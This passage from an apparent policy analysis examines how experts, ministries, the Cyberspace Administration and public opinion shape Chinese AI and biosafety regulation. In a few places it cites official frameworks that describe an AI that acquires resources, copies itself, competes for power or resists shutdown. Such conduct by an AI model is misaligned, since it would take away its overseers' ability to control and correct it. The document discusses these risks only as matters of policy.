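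This route also fails when experts say only what the party already permits. An adviser who wants to keep a committee seat has good reason to wait for the leadership's wording and then repeat it. The clearest sign is timing. If a scientist first speaks of a danger after a leader has mentioned it in a speech, and uses the same words, the leader probably influenced the scientist. Another sign is vagueness, as when an expert warns of risks in general but never mentions a Chinese company, a ministry or a measure that would cost anyone money. Zheng's speech in July 2025 is hard to judge because it came after Xi's remarks but was more specific than they were.

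Advisers most often fail by getting their concerns into official documents without getting rules that act on them. China's AI documents now contain a good deal of language about loss of control. The internet regulator's 2024 safety framework described an AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power, and the 2025 edition added the principle of preventing loss of control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Neither edition appears to have forced a developer to hold back a model because of that risk. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which came out of the 2025 conference in Shanghai, called for risk testing and emergency response, but Concordia AI could find no government body publicly responsible for carrying it out.

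The sign of this failure is a text that could not pass the enforcement test. The May 2026 joint guidelines on AI agents are a little more promising. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and a regulator could at least check whether they have.

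## Persuading the party bodies and ministries that write China's rules

Xi Jinping sets the direction of China's AI policy, as when he said in 2018 that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable, and party offices and ministries work out what that means and write the rules. At first he left the details to them. When Sheehan traced the first three binding regulations to their sources, he found none of the state media reports of Xi directing the work that are common in other fields, and none of the uncompromising choices that usually mark Xi's interventions. Officials in these bodies are therefore worth persuading even when the Politburo is out of reach. But Sheehan was writing in 2023, and Xi has talked about AI much more since then, so he may now take a closer interest in the details.

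### From a worry to a rule

Sheehan describes the process as a funnel with four layers. A new technology or a scandal creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology shape how officials understand the problem, and rule out some answers. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue about what to do, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into a regulation. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

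China's rule on deepfakes is a typical example. Face-swap videos had drawn public attention online. Between 2017 and 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), regulators issued stopgap measures for particular applications and asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to study the options. Companies also joined the debate. Tencent, one of China's largest internet firms, popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" in place of the politically toxic "deepfakes", and the new term ended up in the regulation's title.

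In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in a long list of problems to address by 2025. This gave a mandate to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has been the lead agency for AI. By Sheehan's account, the CAC had helped shape that mandate by bringing these issues to the party's top bodies. CAC officials, who often get help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, then wrote a draft rule and published it for comment in January 2022. The industry and public security ministries co-signed the final version that November. Co-signing commits a ministry to a rule and makes its staff available to enforce it.

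The main enforcement tool is a registry that the CAC created under its earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. Developers must file information about how they trained an algorithm, along with their own assessment of its risks. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology when they first met the companies that company staff had to explain it with metaphors. But the officials gained experience, and they could reuse the registry for later rules.

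The deepfake rule took about five years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finished it. The rule technically covered most chatbots, but the CAC judged it inadequate and published a new draft in less than five months. It could move quickly because it already had the registry, a text to adapt and a circle of scholars who knew the subject. An advocate who wants a safety test in a Chinese rule should probably have the wording ready before the next rush, because officials under pressure will reuse whatever is available.

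### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023. The final rules came out in July and took effect on 15 August. They were softer on nearly every point that had worried developers.

| | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services offered to the public in China, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
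| **Training data** | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| **Output** | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| **Forbidden output** | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
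| **Users** | Must give their real identities | No such clause |
| **Fines** | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No separate fines, since existing laws apply |
| **Issued by** | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other bodies |

No developer could have met the April draft's standard for data and output, because language models learn from huge quantities of unchecked text and sometimes make things up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the pushback from China's AI policy community as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published articles that proposed specific changes to the draft. Large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes, especially Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users a month before the draft. Many of the scholars' suggestions appeared in the final text.

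Economic conditions also strengthened the critics' case. China's growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and new American export controls threatened their supply of advanced chips. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who took a leading part in the debate, titled her analysis with a party catchphrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, signed the final rules second, after the CAC.

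This is good evidence that outsiders can change a Chinese rule between the draft and the final text. The proposals were public and came before the decision, and anyone can compare the two versions. The scholars' contribution is less clear. The weak economy would probably have led the NDRC to demand some relief anyway, so the scholars, like Gorbachev's advisers, probably shaped the change more than they caused it.

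The episode is less encouraging for anyone who wants stricter rules. Every successful critic asked the government to relax something, and companies with money at stake asked for the same. The CAC also kept the requirements it cared about most. Providers still had to uphold "core socialist values", and any service able to influence public opinion still had to pass a security assessment and file with the registry. For loss of control, the new exemption may matter more than anything else in the text, because it lets a company train a dangerous model and use it internally without coming under these rules.

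### What each body wants

The American debate about AI is mostly between safety and speed, but SCSP (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed. SCSP is an American group concerned with technological competition with China, so it has some reason to stress the differences, but its account of the bureaucracy fits the history of the 2023 rules well.

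| Body | What it mainly wants | What it can do | What might interest it in catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAC** | Control over what people see and say online | Draft rules, run the registry, assess models before launch | Tests that fit into its existing checks |
| **Ministry of State Security** | Protection from foreign spies and threats to party rule | Investigate, warn, influence other security bodies | Evidence that an enemy could steal a model or attack infrastructure with one |
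| **NDRC** | Growth and fast adoption of AI | Set plans, review the economic effects of new rules | Cheap measures against an accident that would set the industry back |
| **Industry ministry** | Use of AI in factories and services | Shape industrial standards, run tests through its think tank | Safety marks that help firms sell abroad |
| **Science ministry** | Strong research within ethical limits | Fund projects, set rules for ethics review | Review of dangerous experiments before they start |

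The last column is inferred from each body's interests. There is hardly any public record of what safety advocates have told these bodies, or how they replied.

The two camps overlap. The industry ministry joined the CAC in issuing rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises the committee that wrote China's AI safety framework. They also compete. The order of signatures on a Chinese regulation is one measure of a ministry's influence, and Singer and Sheehan explain that such rankings affect budgets and careers. If the NDRC moves up the list, a foreign reader can infer that the rule's drafters probably paid more attention to growth.

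The NDRC also gained influence through a new review that the party calls an evaluation of "macro-policy orientation consistency". Ministries must assess how a new regulation would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. This review could become another veto point for a costly safety rule, and it is easy to overlook because it comes after the experts have agreed.

The science ministry would be the most natural ally for people worried about loss of control. It ran the committee that Xue Lan chaired and helped write China's trial rules on ethics review in science. But it signed neither the algorithm rule nor the deepfake rule, and SCSP finds that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bodies. An advocate who persuades only the science ministry will probably get a statement of principles rather than a binding rule, which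 needs at least the CAC's consent and no objection from the NDRC.

### *Anquan* as an argument

*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an advocate can present loss of control as another of the security threats that Chinese officials already accept. Xi's doctrine of "holistic national security" covers the economy, food, data and much else besides the military. An official who would ignore a foreign theory about machines with their own goals would find it harder to ignore a threat to national *anquan*. The advocate can argue that the CAC's existing duty to keep AI "safe and controllable" also covers a system that copies itself or resists shutdown, and showing this is enough without winning a philosophical argument or asking for a new agency.

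The 2024 safety framework followed this pattern by covering loss of control alongside data leaks and false information. Sheehan has argued that the official meaning of "AI safety" is widening.

Officials may accept the word "safety" but enforce only the part they already cared about. The China Media Project, a research group, examined standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The standards list 31 risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of core socialist values. Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, advocating human rights could count as a threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed China's voluntary safety promises in December 2024 contributed to these standards.

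The project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, and two offered only official statements about the government's good work. This is a small sample, but the standards are strong evidence on their own. Sheehan is right that the meaning has widened, since some of the 31 risks match international concerns, but the China Media Project is right about which meaning comes first.

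Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and specialised CAC teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. The government can therefore test models before the public gets them, which many democracies have struggled to arrange, but it has used that power mainly for censorship.

An advocate can partly protect a proposal from this by asking for something that a censor's question bank can't satisfy, such as a requirement to measure whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus and to report the result before launch. A demand to "prevent AI security risks" is easy to meet by blocking more words. Even with a specific requirement, helping the CAC extend its checks is morally troubling, because a stronger CAC will also be better at suppressing speech, and the advocate can't choose which checks it applies.

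### Biosafety: prepared rules and sudden crises

China has regulated biological risks for longer than AI, so there is more evidence about what experts contributed and which changes happened only after a disaster. The health ministry issued a biosafety standard for microbiology laboratories in 2002. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, specialists prepared a stricter national standard. The government published it in early April 2004 and planned to bring it into force that October.

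In the spring of 2004, two researchers from the national virology institute in Beijing fell ill with SARS. Investigators blamed virus that staff had failed to inactivate properly and then handled outside a high-containment laboratory. Nine people caught the disease, and the mother of one of the researchers died. The head of the national disease-control centre resigned. In November the State Council issued regulations that graded laboratories by danger, required official approval for work on the most dangerous pathogens and set penalties. Most of the technical content already existed, and the escapes gave the government a reason to make it law within months.

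The case of He Jiankui followed a similar course. In November 2018 the Shenzhen biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. The health ministry had banned such pregnancies in 2003, but the ban carried no serious penalty. At the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because no criminal statute covered what he had done to the embryos. In December 2020 legislators amended the criminal law to allow up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited or cloned human embryo, and the amendment took effect in March 2021.

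China began work on its Biosecurity Law before COVID-19, the crisis that people most often credit for it. The legislature had placed the law on a five-year plan in September 2018, among the projects that needed more study, and deputies discussed a first draft in October 2019. In February 2020 Xi told a party commission to speed it up and to treat biosecurity as part of national security. The legislature adopted the law that October, and it took effect in April 2021. The pandemic helps to explain why the law passed a year after its first reading, and why responsibility lies with the party's national security leadership. The law also provides for a committee of experts to advise the bodies that coordinate biosecurity.

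In all three cases, specialists had already written a standard, a ban or a draft. The crises sped up the process, added penalties and drew the attention of senior leaders. An AI accident may not have the same effect. The victims of the laboratory escapes and the embryo experiment were in China and easy to identify, and no large industry depended on continuing what had gone wrong. An AI failure might be hard to trace, and the government might regard the companies responsible as national champions.

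The Biosecurity Law also shows a drawback of *anquan*, the Chinese term in its title, which covers both accidents and deliberate threats. The law governs areas as different as laboratory safety, invasive species and the export of human genetic data. In 2020, while legislators were still working on it, Chinese universities told their researchers that papers on the origin of the COVID-19 virus needed official approval. That made it harder to find out whether there had been another laboratory accident.

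### AI policy in the autumn of 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing AI has to those prepared biosafety texts. The national cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance to update the list of risks and adjust the countermeasures, while keeping the structure of the earlier versions. SCSP reports that the latest framework recognises loss of control and biological risks from AI.

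The language has become stronger over time. The 2025 version raised the possibility of a sudden "leap" in an AI's intelligence, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle of preventing loss of control to human survival, as The Straits Times reported. But the framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

A day before version 3.0 came out, the CAC's own journal published a long essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of risk and put political risk first. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, quotes him as writing that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He feared that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude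 Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers could soon find and exploit software flaws on an industrial scale, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

Chen proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more home-grown technology. He did not propose slowing AI down, and he called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the party worries mostly about losing political control.

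That conclusion fits the order of Chen's list, but his warning about cyberattacks should also be taken at face value. Attacks on power grids and banks would harm people in China whoever governed them, and Chen shares Western safety researchers' concern about models that can carry out such attacks. He could be a useful ally for rules on testing cyber capabilities, protecting models from theft and reporting incidents, but nothing in his argument suggests that he would support limits on how capable Chinese models become. He had already set out the official formula of "coordinating development and security" in an earlier article, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), so the essay was not a sudden change in his views.

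That earlier article appeared in *Qiushi*, the party's main journal of theory. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that on 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. The phrase usually means a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, though some Chinese readers take the journal's term more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence. Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

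The *Qiushi* article can be read as a policy signal. The Central Committee publishes the journal, officials across the country study it, and its editors are unlikely to print a warning about human extinction that the leadership would reject. The argument had also been moving towards the centre of the party press. In February, a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi about why safety should come first in work on superintelligence, and China Daily published the exchange in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). If the article is a signal, lower officials can infer from it that they can now propose measures against loss of control without risking their careers.

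Others may take the article as *Qiushi*'s own view. It did not announce a policy or call for a slowdown, and the journal publishes many articles that lead to nothing. It also came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when the leadership may have wanted to look responsible. Ten days later, *The intelligent economy* (2026), published in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, promoted AI as a source of growth.

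The truth probably lies between these two readings. The article probably widened what Chinese officials and scholars can safely say, which is a real gain in access but not evidence of adoption. The growth propaganda ten days later is weak evidence against it, since the party has always intended to pursue both aims. Better evidence of adoption would be the same warning under Xi's name, in a plan approved by the Central Committee, or in a CAC draft that imposes requirements on developers. If none of these has appeared by the end of 2027, the second reading will look much stronger.

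### How this route fails

Advocates are often disappointed by standards that nobody has to follow, and China's formal labels are a poor guide to which standards matter in practice. The 2025 standards for generative AI are officially "recommended", yet developers take them seriously because the CAC checks models against its requirements before letting them launch. The safety framework has no such check. China's standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to. An advocate can judge a new standard by whether a model that fails the test can still go on sale.

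A binding rule can be just as ineffective if it is too vague to apply. The algorithm regulation required companies to "actively transmit positive energy", and Singer and Sheehan count this among the provisions that officials could not enforce. A requirement to "prevent loss of control" could easily have the same problem. If two inspectors could disagree about whether the same company had complied, the rule needs a number, a named test or a deadline.

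Enforcement in China also tends to come in campaigns separated by long quiet periods. From 2020 to 2022, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a finance company, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing firm Didi. The government eased enforcement after growth slowed and ChatGPT appeared. Singer and Sheehan see a regular cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. By 2025 the pattern had become harder to predict, because Chinese AI was doing well while the economy was not.

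Campaigns can work against visible abuses. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 products in the first months of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. But campaigns are badly suited to rare disasters, which can happen while the regulator is busy with something else. The typical signs of a campaign are a burst of activity after a scandal, large published totals of deleted posts and banned apps, and no permanent inspectors or routine reports afterwards.

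The hardest obstacle is that officials have targets for growth and hardly any for safety. Under the "AI+" initiative, the State Council wants more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Provinces have added their own targets. Liaoning, for example, has promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Local leaders have to explain to their superiors why they missed such a target, but probably not why they skipped a safety review, unless something goes wrong.

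These priorities have already delayed the planned national AI law. In June 2023 the State Council said it would begin preparing a draft for the legislature that year. The government then put the law off in favour of smaller changes to existing rules, and in August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official was still saying that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), reporting on Chen's essay, acknowledged that technology was outpacing existing laws. If the draft appears, its clauses on dangerous models will matter less than whether the official in charge of them can delay a launch the NDRC wants.

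## When public opinion moves policy in China

Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, but the government watches public opinion closely and sometimes changes course after an outcry. Its leaders fear unrest, and they also need citizens to tell them what local officials are hiding.

The sociologist Sun Liping estimated that China had 180,000 protests, riots and strikes, officially called "mass incidents", in 2010 (cited in King, Pan and Roberts, 2013, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*). Most are small, such as villagers objecting to a land sale or workers demanding unpaid wages. But protests preceded the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments, and China's leaders worry that the same could happen to them. They therefore count protests when they evaluate local officials, so a mayor who ignores an angry neighbourhood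 may lose a promotion.

Beijing needs information because China is so large that it relies on local governments to carry out its policies and, to a large extent, to report how well they have done so. Even outside inspectors may not be independent of local governments. The central government transferred air-monitoring stations from local governments to private firms it chose, but Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the local governments then bought significantly more from the firms monitoring them. People who live beside a smelter have no such reason to please local officials. The environment ministry's 12369 hotline and website received 1.86 million complaints between 2017 and 2019, and officials at every level could see them.

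### Why complaint is safer than organising

A government that fears unrest but needs information will want people to complain without joining together. King and colleagues tested whether China's censors work this way. In the first half of 2011 their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then repeatedly checked which posts had disappeared. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

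The censors did not delete harsh criticism of the government more often than other posts, even when it was vicious, which suggests that their aim was not to protect the government's reputation. Deletions rose sharply when many people were writing about an event that could bring crowds together outside the government's control. At those times the censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of Ai Weiwei's arrest on 3 April 2011, when posts about him and censorship both surged.

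The data exclude Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, and any posts that automatic filters blocked before they appeared. The data also predate Xi Jinping's rule, during which the police have become much harsher towards individual critics. Insulting Xi by name is now a serious risk, even if nobody joins in. The distinction probably still holds for complaints about companies and local officials, which are the most likely to change policy.

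### How smog became a national priority

From 2008 the US embassy in Beijing published its own readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. China's official index left these particles out, and the city had also stopped counting some monitoring stations in heavily polluted districts. Schwabe reports that Beijing's official index averaged 78.5 in 2012, which counted as "good", while the embassy's yearly averages between 2009 and 2013 were all above 150, or "unhealthy".

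China had blocked Twitter, where the embassy posted its numbers, but people copied them onto Weibo. During a smoggy spell in the autumn of 2011, Pan Shiyi, a property developer with millions of followers, began reposting the readings. That November he ran an online poll on whether China should adopt a PM2.5 standard. Tens of thousands of people voted, and more than nine in ten said yes. Within weeks the environment ministry published a draft standard with a limit on PM2.5. Beijing started to release its own readings in January 2012, and the State Council approved the national standard a month later.

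The public probably helped make PM2.5 measurement compulsory and bring it forward, but it didn't give officials the idea. The ministry had been revising the standard since before the poll, and a 2010 draft had included PM2.5 as an optional measurement.

On 12 January 2013, the US embassy's air-quality index for Beijing reached 755 on a scale meant to end at 500, and even the state media covered the smog prominently. In September the State Council issued a national action plan that required Beijing and the surrounding region to cut PM2.5 by 25 per cent by 2017. In March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared "war" on pollution, and the legislature strengthened the environmental protection law the next month.

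The effect of the smog can be judged by comparing this plan with the one before it. Only weeks before the smog, the government had published a plan to cut fine particles in the same region by about 6 per cent over five years. Reducing fine particles was therefore already official policy, and the ministry already had the monitors and most of the measures, but in 2013 the government roughly quadrupled the target.

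Public anger is the most obvious explanation for that jump, though not the only one. A new leadership had just taken office and wanted early achievements. It also wanted to close surplus steel and cement plants, and a clean-air campaign gave it a popular reason to do so. The expert assessments of climate change described earlier had already given ministries grounds for burning less coal. Without the anger, the government would probably still have moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

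The plan was also enforced. Beijing's average PM2.5 fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017, narrowly meeting its target. Officials moved so quickly that in the plan's last winter they removed coal stoves from some villages in Hebei before the gas supply had arrived.

During this campaign, the government censored a film by the campaign's best-known supporter. On 28 February 2015 Chai Jing, a former state television journalist, released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog that drew more than 100 million views within days. The website of the *People's Daily* carried it, and the new environment minister thanked her. Chai urged viewers to call the official hotline. About a week later, with the national legislature in session, censors removed the film from Chinese video sites.

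The government kept its pollution policy, so it can't have objected simply to the film's message. The removal fits what King and colleagues found, because an enormous audience was discussing one subject at a politically sensitive time. But Chai had also attacked the state oil companies for their influence over fuel standards, and they may have complained. Nationalism is another risk for such a campaign. According to a study of online discussion about the film, summarised on the research blog snurb.info, some nationalists treat environmental complaints as a threat to the nation, while others see clean air as a way of defending it.

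### Two experiments on complaining

The smog happened only once, so nobody can know what the government would have done without it. But researchers can send complaints at random and see what officials do.

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) covers all 24,620 industrial plants that had to publish hourly emissions data, which together produced more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Regulators already had the data and could act on it, yet a third of the plants broke a pollution limit at some point in 2019.

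The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. If a plant in the control group broke a limit, they did nothing. If a plant in the private group broke one, a volunteer complained to the regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or telephoned the company. If a plant in the public group broke one, a volunteer posted a similarly worded complaint on Weibo and tagged the local environment bureau. The experiment ran from May to December 2020, and the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

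On an average day, 0.94 per cent of the plants in the control group broke a pollution limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24 per cent and public complaints by about 62 per cent. Public complaints also cut the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent. Private complaints had much smaller effects on both, too small to distinguish from chance.

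The researchers paid a marketing firm to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, where an ordinary post got fewer than one. Regulators were about 40 per cent more likely to reply to these posts than to the other public posts, and over 60 per cent more likely to document an inspection. In interviews, regulators said that politicians pressed them to go easy on important employers, but that a protest could end their careers. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted the regulators' attention from growth towards preventing unrest.

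Regulators may have achieved this result by neglecting other factories. To check, the researchers varied the share of plants that would draw a complaint if they broke a limit, setting it at 95 per cent in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Untreated plants did not pollute more in the 95 per cent cities, and sulphur dioxide in the outside air was about 3.5 per cent lower there, although that estimate is imprecise. The air readings came from a separate network of monitors, so they also make it less likely that the factories had tampered with their own meters.

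The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, released two evaluations of the paper in August 2023, before it came out and separately from the journal's own refereeing: Kubinec and Reinstein's *Evaluation 1 of "Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?"* (2023) and an anonymous reviewer and Reinstein's *Evaluation 2* (2023). Reinstein and O'Garra's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2023) accompanies them.

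The effect may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because these factories could comply so easily. On site visits, the researchers saw that almost all the large plants already had the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy, so a complaint only had to get them to switch it back on.

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request for help on the official web forums of 2,103 county governments, 73 per cent of China's counties. The supposed writer and his wife had lost their jobs, had a sick mother and a son at school, and could not get *dibao*, the minimum income benefit. A quarter of the counties received only this request. For the rest, the researchers added either a threat of joint action with people in the same position, a threat to complain to higher officials, or a claim of long and loyal party membership. They checked for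 replies after 10 and 20 working days.

| Added to the letter | Any reply (32% without it) | Reply that anyone could read (21% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat of joint action** | +10 points | +10 points |
| **Threat to report upward** | +8 points | +5 points, could be chance |
| **Claim of party loyalty** | +4 points, could be chance | +4 points, could be chance |

The two threats had similar effects on whether officials replied, but only the hint of joint action clearly made them more likely to answer in public, perhaps because they wanted everyone in the same position to see that the government was helping. This hint was very mild, since the writer said only that he and others would "try to figure out what we can do together".

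Experiments on threatening to report officials to their superiors have had mixed results. Such threats made county governments more responsive, but Buntaine and colleagues found no such effect when they added a similar threat to some of their private messages. They suggest that the threat added little because higher officials could already see complaints on the environment ministry's platform. If so, reporting a problem to higher levels works best where the central government can't already see it.

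Neither experiment tested whether public opinion can create a national policy. Buntaine and colleagues asked regulators to enforce limits that Beijing had set, using data that it had ordered the factories to publish. Chen and colleagues asked for help with an existing welfare programme and measured only written replies, not whether anyone received money. The experiments provide strong evidence that citizens can improve enforcement, but very little evidence about whether they can get a policy adopted, which an advocate of new AI rules would need first.

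### Three harder cases

Public anger over the treatment of China's food-delivery riders helped add worker protections to a national regulation. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of how delivery platforms' algorithms kept shortening the time allowed for each order. Riders ran red lights and drove against the traffic to avoid fines for lateness. The article spread widely, and within a day or so the two main platforms, Ele.me and Meituan, promised more flexible delivery times. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". The regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, then required companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays.

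The article came before the clause, and the public reaction explains the clause better than any earlier party priority does. But the government wanted the regulation mainly to control information, as Sheehan found, and would have issued it without the public reaction. It was also already campaigning against large technology companies and was happy to blame them.

Enforcement was weaker, and in November 2024 the internet regulator started another campaign against algorithm abuses that again covered riders' delivery times. Although the government acted on the riders' complaint, police detained one of their organisers, Chen Guojiang, in February 2021 and held him for most of a year. Chen ran large chat groups where riders shared advice and sought help.

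The public resisted genetically modified crops, which officials and scientists wanted. In 2009 the agriculture ministry gave safety certificates to two kinds of insect-resistant rice, but no company was allowed to sell the seed to farmers. Opposition grew after 2012, when Greenpeace drew attention to a study in which researchers had fed modified rice to schoolchildren in Hunan without properly informing their parents. A well-known television presenter made a film against modified food, and an army general suggested that such food might be a Western plot. When the food scientists Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker surveyed 2,063 people in 2016, 47 per cent had a negative view of modified food, and 14 per cent thought it was a form of bioterrorism against China.

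The government kept paying for the research but held back genetically modified crops for more than a decade. It acted only when trade conflict with the United States made dependence on imported soybeans look dangerous. At the end of 2023 it licensed companies to sell modified maize and soybean seed. Both crops mostly become animal feed or oil, so people seldom eat them directly, unlike rice.

Public opinion probably contributed to the delay, especially for rice, but some of the opposition came from inside the elite. Xi said in 2013 that China should be bold in research but careful in spreading the crops, and should not let foreign companies dominate the market. The case suggests that the Chinese public can slow a technology more easily than it can get a new safeguard adopted, because a cautious official can satisfy opponents by doing nothing. The popular fears were also quite different from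 the scientists' concerns, so a campaign to make the public fear a technology may spread fears that experts don't share. Such a campaign would not easily work against AI, which hundreds of millions of people in China already use.

The most dramatic case is the end of "zero-COVID", the policy of stopping every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Over the next few days people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls.

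The protests do not fully explain the change in policy, because the government had begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, about two weeks before the fire. The Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and reported infections reached a record of about 40,000 a day. Local governments were also running out of money for tests, and the economy was suffering. Given their timing, the protests may also have contributed, and there is some evidence that the leadership was aware of them. European officials said that Xi told Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, on 1 December that the protesters were mainly students frustrated after three years of the pandemic.

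Either the spread of the virus or the strain on the budget would probably have ended the zero-COVID policy within months, even without the protests. The protests may well have determined the week in which it ended, and they may also have made the exit more abrupt. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccination, and several outside estimates put the deaths that followed at between one and two million. The protesters had demanded an end to the policy without saying how to end it safely. Police later tracked down many of them and detained some, although the government had by then done much of what they asked.

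### What the Chinese public thinks about AI

The best recent comparison of public attitudes is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,036 in China. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the choices show how much each one mattered.

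Across the seven countries, respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Government authority and international rules were also more popular than the alternatives, but by only about a quarter of that margin.

China differed from the other countries in several ways. Its respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, and had the strongest preference for government over company control. They preferred national rules to international ones. They also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the gap was not statistically significant (p=0.072), meaning that if Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The preference became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that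 adjust the sample to match the population. Chinese respondents therefore probably do prefer safety, but much less strongly than people in Britain or Germany.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government authority 8.6 points stronger. These results don't show that Chinese officials care less about AI safety than the Chinese public does, because the comparison combines all seven countries, the researchers had not planned it in advance, and it defines elites by education, income and occupation rather than political office.

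There are other reasons to be cautious about the Chinese figures. The respondents came from online panels, and 46 per cent of them were in the highest education group, so poorer and rural people were underrepresented. Weighting by age, gender and education can't fully correct for that. In a one-party state, some people may also choose "government authorities" over "technology firms" because it sounds more loyal. Careless answers are less of a problem, because 69 per cent of the Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, more than in most of the other countries, and the results were much the same among those who passed.

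Above all, the survey had no question about loss of control. "AI requires regulation" could mean that the government should stop fraud, protect jobs or remove offensive content. Other polling suggests that people in China are mostly hopeful about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

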